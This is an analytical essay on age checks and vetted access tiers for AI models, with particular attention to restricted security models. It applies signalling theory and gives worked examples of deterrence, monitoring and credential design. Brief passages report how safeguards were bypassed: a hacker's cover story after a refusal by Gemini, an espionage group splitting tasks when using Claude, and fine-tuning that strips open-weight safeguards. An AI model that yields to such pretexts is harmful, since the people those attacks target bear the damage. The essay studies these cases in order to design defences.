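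### The case against

Age checks do stop some people. The best argument against them is that they might turn away a mildly curious 13-year-old and thousands of adults who dislike showing ID, but not the 16-year-old who visits every night.

Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, turns this into a cost-benefit test for US pornography laws. In his model, a law is worthwhile if

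d₁ × m × h > d₂ × a × b,

where m and a are the numbers of minors and adults who would view pornography, d₁ and d₂ are the shares of each that the law deters, h is the harm a deterred minor avoids, and b is the benefit a deterred adult loses. From survey figures, Ford estimates that there are about 25 adult viewers for every viewer aged 13 to 17. If h and b are equal, the law has to deter minors at 25 times the rate it deters adults. If the harm to a minor is five times as large as the benefit to an adult, it still has to deter minors at five times the rate.

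Ford doubts that any such law does this, because minors use VPNs at least as readily as adults. He cites surveys finding that 32 percent of US adults used VPNs and 41 percent of 11- to 14-year-olds used them regularly. From these figures he calculates a ratio of 1.25 between the deterrence rates for minors and adults, so the harm to a minor would have to be 20 times the benefit to an adult. He seems to have divided the wrong numbers, since VPN users are the people the law does not deter. If it deters everyone else, the rates are 59 percent for minors and 68 percent for adults. The ratio is then 0.87, and the harm would have to be about 29 times the benefit, which strengthens Ford's case.

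The weakness of Ford's case is that both rates are guesses. In the US browsing data, adults' viewing time fell by about 10 percent, far less than 68 percent, and nobody has measured the rate for minors. The ratio also depends on the design of the check. Pornhub blocked everyone in most of these states, so adults there had no way to qualify. A check that stopped 60 percent of minors and 2 percent of adults would have a ratio of 30 and pass his test even with harm and benefit weighted equally.

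Some honest people can't pass a check. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 percent of US adults have no driving licence or similar photo ID. The researchers think the worst outcome is a system that minors easily bypass while everyone else loses privacy. They don't demand perfection, because no system would achieve it. They prefer methods that are slightly less reliable but have far fewer side effects, since a VPN gets round an intrusive check as easily as a mild one.

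Suppose 30 percent of children use a VPN to avoid the check. A flawless check then stops 70 percent of children, and one that misses a tenth of those who face it stops 63 percent. The extra seven percentage points may not justify collecting everyone's passport.

### Many small harms or one disaster

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people apply for access to a powerful AI model, and 100 of them are malicious. A check stops 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the honest ones. It admits 97,902 honest users and 10 malicious ones, and turns away 1,998 honest people, about 22 for every malicious applicant it stops.

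Suppose the malicious applicants are fraudsters who would each steal the same amount. Blocking 90 percent of them would then cut the total stolen by 90 percent. The check is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping one fraudster outweighs the harm of refusing 22 honest people.

Now suppose the 100 malicious applicants want to start a pandemic, one success is enough for disaster, and each applicant who gets access has an independent 5 percent chance of succeeding. Without the check, all 100 get access, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent. With the check, 10 get access, and the chance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The check that almost solved the fraud problem leaves an unacceptable risk here. To bring the risk down to 1 percent, the check would have to stop about 99.8 percent of malicious applicants.

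However, the result depends heavily on how likely each malicious user is to succeed:

| Each malicious user's chance of success | Risk of disaster without the check | Risk with the check | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 40% | 60% |
| 1% | 63% | 10% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 90% |

An imperfect check can therefore be very useful against a catastrophe that is already unlikely. It helps much less when there are so many capable attackers that one will probably succeed anyway.

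These figures also assume that the ten who get through are no more capable than the 90 who don't. Critics of age checks would expect them to be more capable, because skill and determination help people both to pass a check and to do damage afterwards. Suppose each of the ten has a 20 percent chance of success and each of the other 90 has about a 3.3 percent chance, which keeps the average at 5 percent. The check still stops 90 percent of the malicious applicants, but it reduces the expected number of successes by only 60 percent, from five to two, and the risk of at least one success only from 99 to 89 percent.

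### When talk is cheap

To stop dangerous people in particular, a service needs evidence that honest users can supply but impostors can't. The weakest kind is what economists call cheap talk, a statement anyone can make without effort or expense, whether or not it is true.

Cheap talk is sometimes believable. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her ability when her employer does not. If she would find the hard job stressful with low ability and the easy job boring with high ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

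A birth date typed into an adults-only site is like Sally's claim about the better-paid job. Adults and children both want the site to treat them as adults, so both enter an adult's date. By contrast, someone who tells a chatbot that she is new to chemistry probably is, because she wants an explanation she can follow.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the cases in between, where the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. A precise claim isn't credible because if the listener always subtracted a fixed amount, the speaker would add that amount to her claim. But she can sometimes credibly report which of several broad ranges she falls in, because claiming the next range up may exaggerate more than she wants to. The paper shows that talk can carry more information when the two sides' interests are closer.

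Suppose a video app has one tier for children under 13 and one for adults. A 12-year-old who wants slightly more grown-up videos may still give her real age if the adult tier would bore or upset her. If the app adds a tier for 13- to 15-year-olds, she will probably claim to be 13. This kind of honesty is easily lost, and the many British children who pass as adults on social media evidently aren't put off by the adult version.

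Farrell and Rabin say that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. Some children enter their real birth dates, but a service that relies on their honesty treats them worse than children who lie.

### When passing has a cost

Evidence can be more informative than talk if it is harder for impostors to produce than for honest people. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how this works for education. In its example, an employer can't tell before hiring which workers will produce a value of 1 and which will produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else.

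The less productive workers will skip education if 2 − y is less than 1, so y must be above 1. The more productive workers will get it if 2 − y/2 is more than 1, so y must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 years therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, no requirement could separate them.

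By the same reasoning, a check on an access tier separates honest users from impostors if the burden of passing outweighs the benefit of access for impostors but not for honest users. That burden includes effort, money, lost privacy and the risk of punishment.

Spence's example also shows why checks should be no harder than necessary. A requirement of 1.9 years of education separates the workers no better than one of 1.1 years, but it costs each productive worker 0.95 instead of 0.55. Even the lower requirement can leave everyone worse off. If the groups are the same size and the employer ignores education, everyone earns 1.5. With the requirement, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive ones keep less than 1.5 after paying for education. An access tier can still be worthwhile because it may prevent harm to other people, a benefit with no equivalent in Spence's example.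 But that benefit must outweigh the burden on honest users.

### A birth date, a passport and an employer's word

A false birth date costs a child nothing, so it can't separate children from adults.

A passport check works better. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can change, from indices, which they can't, and he counts age as an index because nobody chooses it. But a website can check only a document and perhaps a face, and a child may be able to use a parent's with almost no effort if the parent helps.

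*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. It traces these models to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. A good passport check is close to this situation. Silence can be revealing in these models, because people with favourable evidence have every reason to show it. That inference is unreliable for age checks, since many adults withhold their passports for privacy.

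For security work, a passport check keeps out malicious hackers only if they fear the consequences, since they can pass it under their real names as easily as honest testers can. If a hacker values access at $10,000 and thinks he has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the punishment has to be as bad as losing $200,000 to deter him.

An employer's endorsement is usually easy for a genuine tester to get and much harder for an impostor. If a convincing front company costs $20,000 to set up, requiring an endorsement will deter someone who hopes to steal $5,000 but not a gang that expects to make a million. The requirement can also deter an honest independent researcher, who has no employer to endorse her and may find that proving her profession takes more effort than the access is worth.

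### When another model would do

An access tier can prevent only the harm that people couldn't do with a substitute. For AI, the main substitutes are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No company checks who is using a downloaded copy. Users can also disable a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples, according to research described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, would help with developing cyberattacks even with its safeguards intact.

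These models are not far behind in hacking. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the most capable models released four months before it, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched one released five months before it. During 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models about a year behind. Both figures are for overall capability rather than hacking, and the report's data are from 2025.

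The gap also seems wider for the hardest attacks. In July 2026, the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model soon to be available for download (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of building complete attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Chrome (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The previous best open-weight model scored 24 percent, and the leading closed models scored much higher. AISI still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

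How much harm a check prevents depends partly on what the people it stops can use instead. In the worked example, suppose each of the 90 malicious applicants whom the check stops switches to an open-weight model, which gives them a 4 percent chance of success instead of 5 percent. The expected number of successes then falls from 5 to 4.1, a reduction of 18 percent rather than the 90 percent it would be if they had no substitute, and the risk of at least one success stays above 98 percent. If the open-weight model gives them only a 0.5 percent chance, the expected number falls by 81 percent. The check stops the same 90 applicants in both cases, so a company can't estimate how much harm the check prevents if it knows only the check's accuracy.

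Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks it is no longer possible to restrict strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That seems right in the long run, but delaying attackers' access by a few months is still useful. Defenders with early access can find and fix flaws, and a flaw that everyone has patched stays closed when attackers get a similar model. The benefit shrinks as the delay does, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's concern that defenders are getting less time to prepare.

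The delay an attacker faces can differ from the lag between release dates, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out. An attacker may need more time to obtain hardware and get an open-weight model working, or may already use one and lose no time.

Substitutes also help honest people whom a check wrongly refuses. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes a July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Commercial models refused to analyse material from the live attack, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a free model, on its own computers. The safeguards hindered the defenders, and an attacker could have used the same model.

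### Teenagers, criminals and state groups

The evidence on age checks comes mostly from people with little at stake. How far it applies to AI depends on who is trying to get in:

| | Teenagers | Ordinary criminals | State groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Friends, curiosity, convenience | Profit | Intelligence, military or technological advantage |
| Money | Very little, though parents may help | As much as the expected profit justifies | Plenty |
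| Patience | Usually minutes or days | Weeks or months, if it pays | Months or years |
| Fear of getting caught | Low, except by parents | Often high, but lower abroad | Low while they stay in their own country |

These are rough generalisations, and the groups overlap. Some teenagers are skilled hackers, and some criminals work for governments.

For teenagers, most findings on age checks apply directly to chatbots. Teenagers will probably give false birth dates first, borrow a relative's account or face if that fails, and use a VPN only if they need one. Peer pressure may matter less, because a chatbot is still useful after all of a teenager's friends have left it, and losing access to it doesn't cut her off from them. Much of the harm also adds up person by person, so stopping half the teenagers can do a lot of good, though less if the most vulnerable are also the most determined to keep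 the adult version.

Evasion rates from surveys of children are almost no use for predicting what criminals will do, because a fraudster who buys accounts in bulk has little in common with a 13-year-old who types a false birth date. But both tend to take the easiest route. Brown, Davis and Pope found that about half of the viewing time lost by restricted pornography sites moved to sites that ignored the law, and criminals are likely to be at least as willing to switch to a weaker model or a stolen key. Raising the cost of an account can still reduce crime, because some scams make so little money that a small extra cost makes them unprofitable. Most fraud harms one victim at a time, so a service can reduce harm without stopping every gang.

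For state groups, this evidence is useful only for showing weaknesses in the checks, such as accounts that change hands after verification. Surveys and browsing data are poor evidence of how many state groups would give up. The GAO's sham companies are a better guide because the investigators spent months or years preparing, but even they couldn't issue themselves genuine passports. A government can, and it can also own the company that vouches for the applicant. If the application fails, it may have a capable AI model of its own.

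## How can AI access rules allow for false claims?

A service that expects some users to lie can limit what they gain by lying and revoke their access later. For a chatbot with a teen version, this mostly means making that version good enough that adults don't much mind being placed in it by mistake. For a restricted hacking model, it means giving access through organisations that have something to lose, and refusing some requests no matter who makes them.

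### How much evidence is enough?

The more harm a liar could do, the stronger the evidence a service should ask for. Suppose admitting an honest user brings a benefit of B and admitting a dishonest one does harm of H. Admitting everyone who can show a certain piece of evidence does more good than harm if

odds that an applicant is honest × strength of the evidence > H ÷ B,

where the strength is the share of honest applicants who can show the evidence divided by the share of dishonest ones who can. The check in the previous section's example admitted 98 percent of honest applicants and 10 percent of malicious ones, so its strength is 9.8. If 99 in 100 applicants are honest, the odds are 99 to 1, which gives these requirements:

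| Harm from one liar, compared with the benefit to one honest user | Strength needed | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 0.5 | No evidence needed |
| 500 times | 5 | The check above |
| 10,000 times | 101 | Several independent checks |
| 1,000,000 times | 10,101 | Probably nothing available |

Two checks that each have a strength of 9.8 have a combined strength of 96 if they fail independently, but often they don't. For example, a foreign government can supply an applicant with both a passport and an employer.

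The main difficulty is that nobody knows these numbers well, and the share of liars can rise once word spreads that a claim works. A rule based on the harm from a single request also fails if people can split a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces, as the group that used Claude for espionage did. A service therefore has to judge requests from the same account or organisation together.

### Requests that nobody can unlock

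If no available evidence is strong enough to justify access, the service should refuse everyone. A fixed refusal works equally well against an impostor, a thief with a stolen account and a corrupt employee, because it doesn't depend on who is asking. It can still fail if someone tricks the model or uses a different one.

Below that level, a service can unlock requests in steps. In examples OpenAI published in May, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a publicly known software flaw. The version for approved defenders wrote one but declined to aim it at a live system. The specialised security model prepared an attack on the live system but reported testing the attack only on a local practice copy. The user named a target without proving they owned it, so at the top level the protection had to come from OpenAI's vetting and monitoring.

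These refusals also affect honest people. Defenders use such test attacks to confirm that a repair works, so if the ordinary version refuses to help, a security team without approval could be left unsure whether its systems are safe. Fixed refusals are easiest to justify for requests that very few people legitimately need to make, such as detailed help with making a biological weapon.

### Treating unclear cases as teenagers

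A company that can't tell whether a chatbot user is an adult can start them in the teen version and let them prove their age. To protect children who lie at sign-up, the company also has to treat a new user's age as unclear even when they enter an adult birth date.

More caution puts more adults in the wrong version. Suppose 900,000 adults and 100,000 teenagers use a chatbot, and its software can run at either of two settings:

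| Setting | Teenagers in the teen version | Adults in the teen version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70,000 | 27,000 |
| Cautious | 90,000 | 135,000 |

The cautious setting protects 20,000 more teenagers but wrongly treats 108,000 more adults as teenagers, more than five for each extra teenager protected. That may be worthwhile if those adults only lose a few features until they verify their age with a selfie, but probably not if they lose their accounts.

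Adults who are mistaken for children need an easy way to correct the error. Ofcom found that many services with age checks had not fully set up an appeals process. But appeals also create risks, because children can appeal too and the service may collect documents to settle the case. A 2025 breach involving 5CA, a customer-service contractor for the chat platform Discord, may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. 5CA had used the photos to review appeals about age, so some of these users were presumably adults trying to correct a mistake.

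### Limiting second chances

Some of the services Ofcom examined limit retries, impose a waiting period or withdraw a method after repeated failures. Withdrawing the method is probably the most useful, because a child who has failed several face scans then has to pass a different kind of check instead of waiting to try again.

A limit on attempts works only if it applies to the person across accounts. A child who opens a new account gets a fresh set of attempts unless the service recognises her device or face, and recognising her requires storing data about people it has refused. A strict limit also locks out honest users with poor cameras.

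Chatbots have a similar problem with cover stories. After Gemini refused to help one hacker, he claimed to be in a hacking competition, and it then helped. A model could give less weight to a job or purpose that the user mentions only after a refusal. An honest defender might also explain herself at that point, so asking for stronger evidence would be better than refusing automatically. No study described here has tested such a rule.

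### Making access harder to pass on

Someone else can use an account after its owner passes a check. Lavermicocca and colleagues found that 22 of 26 adult sites let one account stream from different devices and networks at the same time, which makes it easy to resell verified access.

Blocking simultaneous use of an account barely affects most honest users. In the earlier example, a reseller spread the $100 cost of a verified account across 50 customers, adding $2 to each customer's price. If the block limited the account to five customers, that share would rise to $20. The block would not stop a brother from verifying an account that only his sister uses.

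Repeating the check might stop a sister from using an account that her brother verified, since he would have to be there each time. Most services in Ofcom's sample don't routinely repeat checks, but a few do so when they notice a change in behaviour or another warning sign. Checking only in those cases is less of a nuisance than checking everyone every month. But if the sister has used the account from the beginning, there is no change in behaviour to detect, so a system that looks only for changes would miss her.

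### Monitoring after approval

Monitoring can catch people who have genuine documents and lie about their intentions, but only after some misuse has happened. For example, Anthropic detected the espionage group after its attacks had begun.

Most alerts will also be false if misuse is rare, as in the bank example, so the first response to an alert should be mild. The company could suspend the riskiest permissions and ask a security tester for proof of the client's consent before it considers a ban.

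Monitoring can help with age too. Lueks and colleagues think continuous age prediction is the only approach that might detect when an account or device has changed hands. Instead of turning prediction off once a user has verified their age, OpenAI could leave it on and ask for another selfie only when an account looks overwhelmingly like a child's.

This would reduce users' privacy, because a chatbot company would have to keep analysing their activity, possibly including very personal conversations. Security firms may also be unwilling to let an AI company retain details of their clients' weaknesses.

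### Organisations with something to lose

An employer knows things an AI company can't easily check, such as who still works there and which clients have agreed to a test. But it will vouch carefully only if it would lose more from a false endorsement than it could gain.

Suppose a security firm values its access at $1 million and thinks it would have a 2 percent chance of losing that access if it made a false endorsement. The expected loss is $20,000, so a $5,000 bribe isn't worth taking. A shell company with no other use for the access has almost nothing to lose. That is a good reason to ask for a record of past work, as Anthropic does in its tier for organisations that test security by staging attacks.

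The threat can also backfire, because a firm may not report a rogue employee if it would lose access by doing so. An AI company could encourage honesty by removing only the employee if the firm reports the abuse promptly, and removing the whole firm if it hides the abuse.

Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them, but they could ask a university, a professional body or a company whose software flaws they have reported. AI companies' schemes are so new that there is little evidence of how well the threat of losing access works.

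### Age signals from phones and app stores

A phone or app store can establish a user's age once and send each app an age band, so that apps don't have to check age separately. *Age Verification Architecture* by Knodel, Scalone and colleagues (2026), a draft technical document, compares the points at which different companies could restrict access, based on how effective each point is and how much privacy users would lose.

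California's AB 1043, due to take effect in January 2027, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup. As passed in 2025, the law relies on the age the account holder enters, so age is still self-declared. This may work better than a birth date box in an app because a parent often sets up a child's first phone.

Using one check for every app changes which children get through. Suppose a girl tries ten apps, each with its own check that has a 20 percent chance of wrongly admitting her. If the errors are independent, she has an 89 percent chance of getting into at least one app. If all ten apps rely on a single check with the same error rate, her chance of getting into any of them falls to 20 percent, but if she succeeds she gets into all ten.

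Lueks and colleagues recommend age checks on the device because it probably already holds the relevant data, so no other company needs to collect it. They warn that this gives Apple and Google more power and could harm open-source systems such as Linux. An app also can't tell whether the age signal from the device is true. Where the law forbids giving minors certain material, they think services need cryptographic proof that an age check took place.

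Ofcom did not include device signals among its four methods for enforcing the under-16 ban. Baker (2026), of the Open Rights Group, a UK digital rights organisation, questioned this because users who have already completed an age check with Apple or Google would have to hand over more data. Ofcom is due to report on app store protections by January 2027.

### Proving age without giving a name

A digital credential can prove a user's age with much less loss of privacy. A bank or government checks the user's age once and issues a signed credential, which the user stores in a wallet app. When a website requires proof, the app shows that the user is over 18, and the website checks that a trusted issuer signed the credential.

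Lueks and colleagues set three privacy requirements. The website should learn only that the user is old enough, the issuer should not learn where the user shows the credential, and websites should not be able to recognise a returning user from the proof. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can meet all three. In this case, the statement is that the user holds a valid credential for someone over 18.

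Some simpler designs protect privacy less. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) describes systems that let users choose which details to share but still depend on a trusted intermediary. An issuer can also give a user a batch of numbered, single-use tokens that each show the holder is over 18. Two websites can't link the user's tokens, but an issuer that keeps a list of the numbers could tell where the user used them.

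Few services accept reusable credentials yet. Ofcom says this is partly because they weren't widely available when services had to introduce checks.

### Untraceable or unshareable?

The better a credential hides its owner's identity, the harder it is to notice that she has lent it to someone. If the credential is designed so that a website can't connect one use with another, an adult who proves her age 50 times looks the same as 50 teenagers who each borrow her credential once.

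Several compromises can limit credential sharing. A phone can lock the credential in its hardware and require the owner's fingerprint, which prevents copying, though the owner could still unlock the phone for a friend. An issuer can limit how many tokens each person gets. A wallet can also give each website a different code for the same user, which would let a website detect heavy sharing and block that code without letting websites use their codes to combine their records.

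Another approach discourages people from sharing credentials. Lueks and colleagues cite a 2001 system by the cryptographers Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya that can be set up so that anyone who lends one credential also lends all their others. A woman might lend a friend's son her proof of age, but not if doing so also gave him access to her bank account.

The right compromise between privacy and traceability depends on the harm that misuse could cause. If an adult lends her proof of age, one more teenager gets the adult version of a chatbot, which hardly justifies recording every website that everyone visits. Traceable access makes more sense for a hacking model, because strangers could suffer serious losses if an approved security tester lends out their access.

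### Who bears the cost of stronger checks?

Stronger checks are hardest on people without documents. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of Americans aged 15 to 19 have no driving licence or similar photo ID. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports that all four of Ofcom's methods for the UK ban require photo ID, so eligible teenagers who don't have it would need to get it. Alternatives help, but they can let citizens prove their age privately while migrants and visitors have to reveal much more.

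Many people who have documents don't want to use them. Ofcom surveyed people who had given up online pornography because of concerns about proving their age. Of these, 76 percent did not want to share personal information with such sites, and 75 percent worried that it would not be protected. Adults may feel less embarrassed about using a chatbot than about watching pornography, but some will probably stay in the teen version to avoid taking a selfie.

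Services can reduce the risk by deleting the evidence quickly. One pornography service told Ofcom that its face-scan supplier keeps images and documents for up to an hour, while a social media service said it keeps data for up to 30 days. Money is a smaller obstacle, since Ofcom estimates that a check costs 5 to 30 pence.

In security, a false refusal can also hurt people who never applied for access, such as patients at a hospital that can't get help analysing a live attack. Hugging Face coped with such refusals by running a free model on its own computers, but a small hospital might not have the staff or equipment. AI companies could approve hospitals in advance and offer a fast emergency route, with temporary access and close monitoring to limit what an impostor could do.

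### Should governments wait?

In a March open letter, more than 400 security and privacy scientists called for a halt to age checks until researchers agree on their benefits and harms. According to Euronews (2026), they consider it "dangerous and socially unacceptable" to introduce checks without understanding the effects on security, privacy and equality. They also warn that people who avoid checks may end up on sites with malware and scams. Informatics Europe, which represents computer science researchers, objects that there is no global system for establishing which proofs of age to trust. It would prefer governments to focus on the sources of harm rather than on users' identities.

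AVPA, the age-check industry's association, replies that the scientists judge all age checks by the worst designs, which are centralised and collect a lot of identity data. Biometric Update reports that supporters of age checks also want independent testing, limits on data collection and separation between the companies involved. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the BBC that platforms must protect people's data but should choose their own methods, because strict rules for pornography sites had failed in other countries.

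As AVPA says, a well-designed credential avoids many of the problems, but only once services adopt it, and most haven't. Rules can also encourage bad designs. EPIC, a US privacy group, and its allies say the Federal Trade Commission's policy lets companies collect data from all users, including children without their parents' consent, to work out who is a child. They want a binding standard based on risk.

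Waiting for consensus also has a drawback, because much of the best evidence comes from checks already in use. Introducing checks gradually, with independent measurement, would produce that evidence while exposing fewer people to a bad design.

### What should AI companies measure?

An AI company could hire testers to apply for access with invented jobs and sham firms, as the GAO did when it tested access to radioactive material. The test should also include genuine applicants to measure false refusals. It needs to be much larger than the GAO's, which used three applications. If 30 independent fake applications all fail, the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as about 10 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). If 300 all fail, the limit falls to about 1 percent.

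The company could test age prediction by recruiting teenagers, with their parents' consent, to use accounts with adult birth dates and extra safeguards against harmful answers. It could then publish the share of these teenagers the software still classified as adults after a day, a week and a month.

Companies should also publish how many people applied to each tier, how many they accepted, how many appeals succeeded, and how many approved users they later found had lied. Ofcom recommends that services track the share of users they classify as adults and the share of appeals they uphold. A sudden change in either share can reveal a problem, though neither is an error rate.

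Finding out where refused users go is harder. A company can survey them, but criminals won't answer honestly. Researchers could recruit a panel of ordinary users who agree to have their devices tracked, as Comscore did, to see how many switch to another chatbot. But the choice of data can still change the conclusion. Ofcom's earlier figures showed UK VPN use falling sharply after a jump in July 2025, while its newer estimates, from a different supplier, show a lasting rise from 1.2 million to 2.2 million daily users.

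Accurate checks also don't guarantee less harm. Miah and Littlewood (2026), in *Online Safety*, note that Ofcom has not seen a material reduction in the harmful content that services show to children, perhaps partly because recommendation systems fail to filter it out.

### A teen version of a chatbot

The company should start by making the adult version safer. If neither version encourages self-harm or emotional dependence, a teenager who lies about her age faces less danger, and so does a vulnerable adult.

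The company can also give teenagers fewer reasons to lie about their age. For instance, if it made the homework study mode optional, more teenagers would accept a version that keeps the most important protections, such as limits on sexual role play.

New users whose age is unclear would start in the teen version. Adults could leave it by providing a selfie, a private credential or a device signal backed by a real age check, and the company would delete any images quickly. It would ask for another check only if an account later looked very much like a child's. Some teenagers would still borrow an adult's proof of age. Since most of the harm grows with the number of teenagers who do this, the company can accept some of it rather than track everyone.

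### A restricted security model

For a hacking model, the company can accept much less sharing. It would help ordinary users find and repair flaws in their own code, and reserve help with live attacks for organisations with a record of security work. Their employees would each sign in with their own security key, and the company would record what they did.

The hardest claim to check is that a tester has permission to attack a particular system. For some systems, the AI company could require the owner to place a code on the system before the model attacks it, as website owners already do to prove they control a domain. This tests permission more directly than a passport or an employer's letter. But a hacker who has already broken in might be able to place the code, and some industrial equipment has no suitable place for one. In those cases, the company could contact the owner using details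 it found independently.

The company would refuse a few requests even from approved testers, such as those to destroy data across many organisations. It would also need an emergency route for defenders and regular tests with covert applicants. These measures would make it harder for an impostor with access to attack strangers, but would do less to stop a corrupt tester from misusing what he learns on an authorised job.
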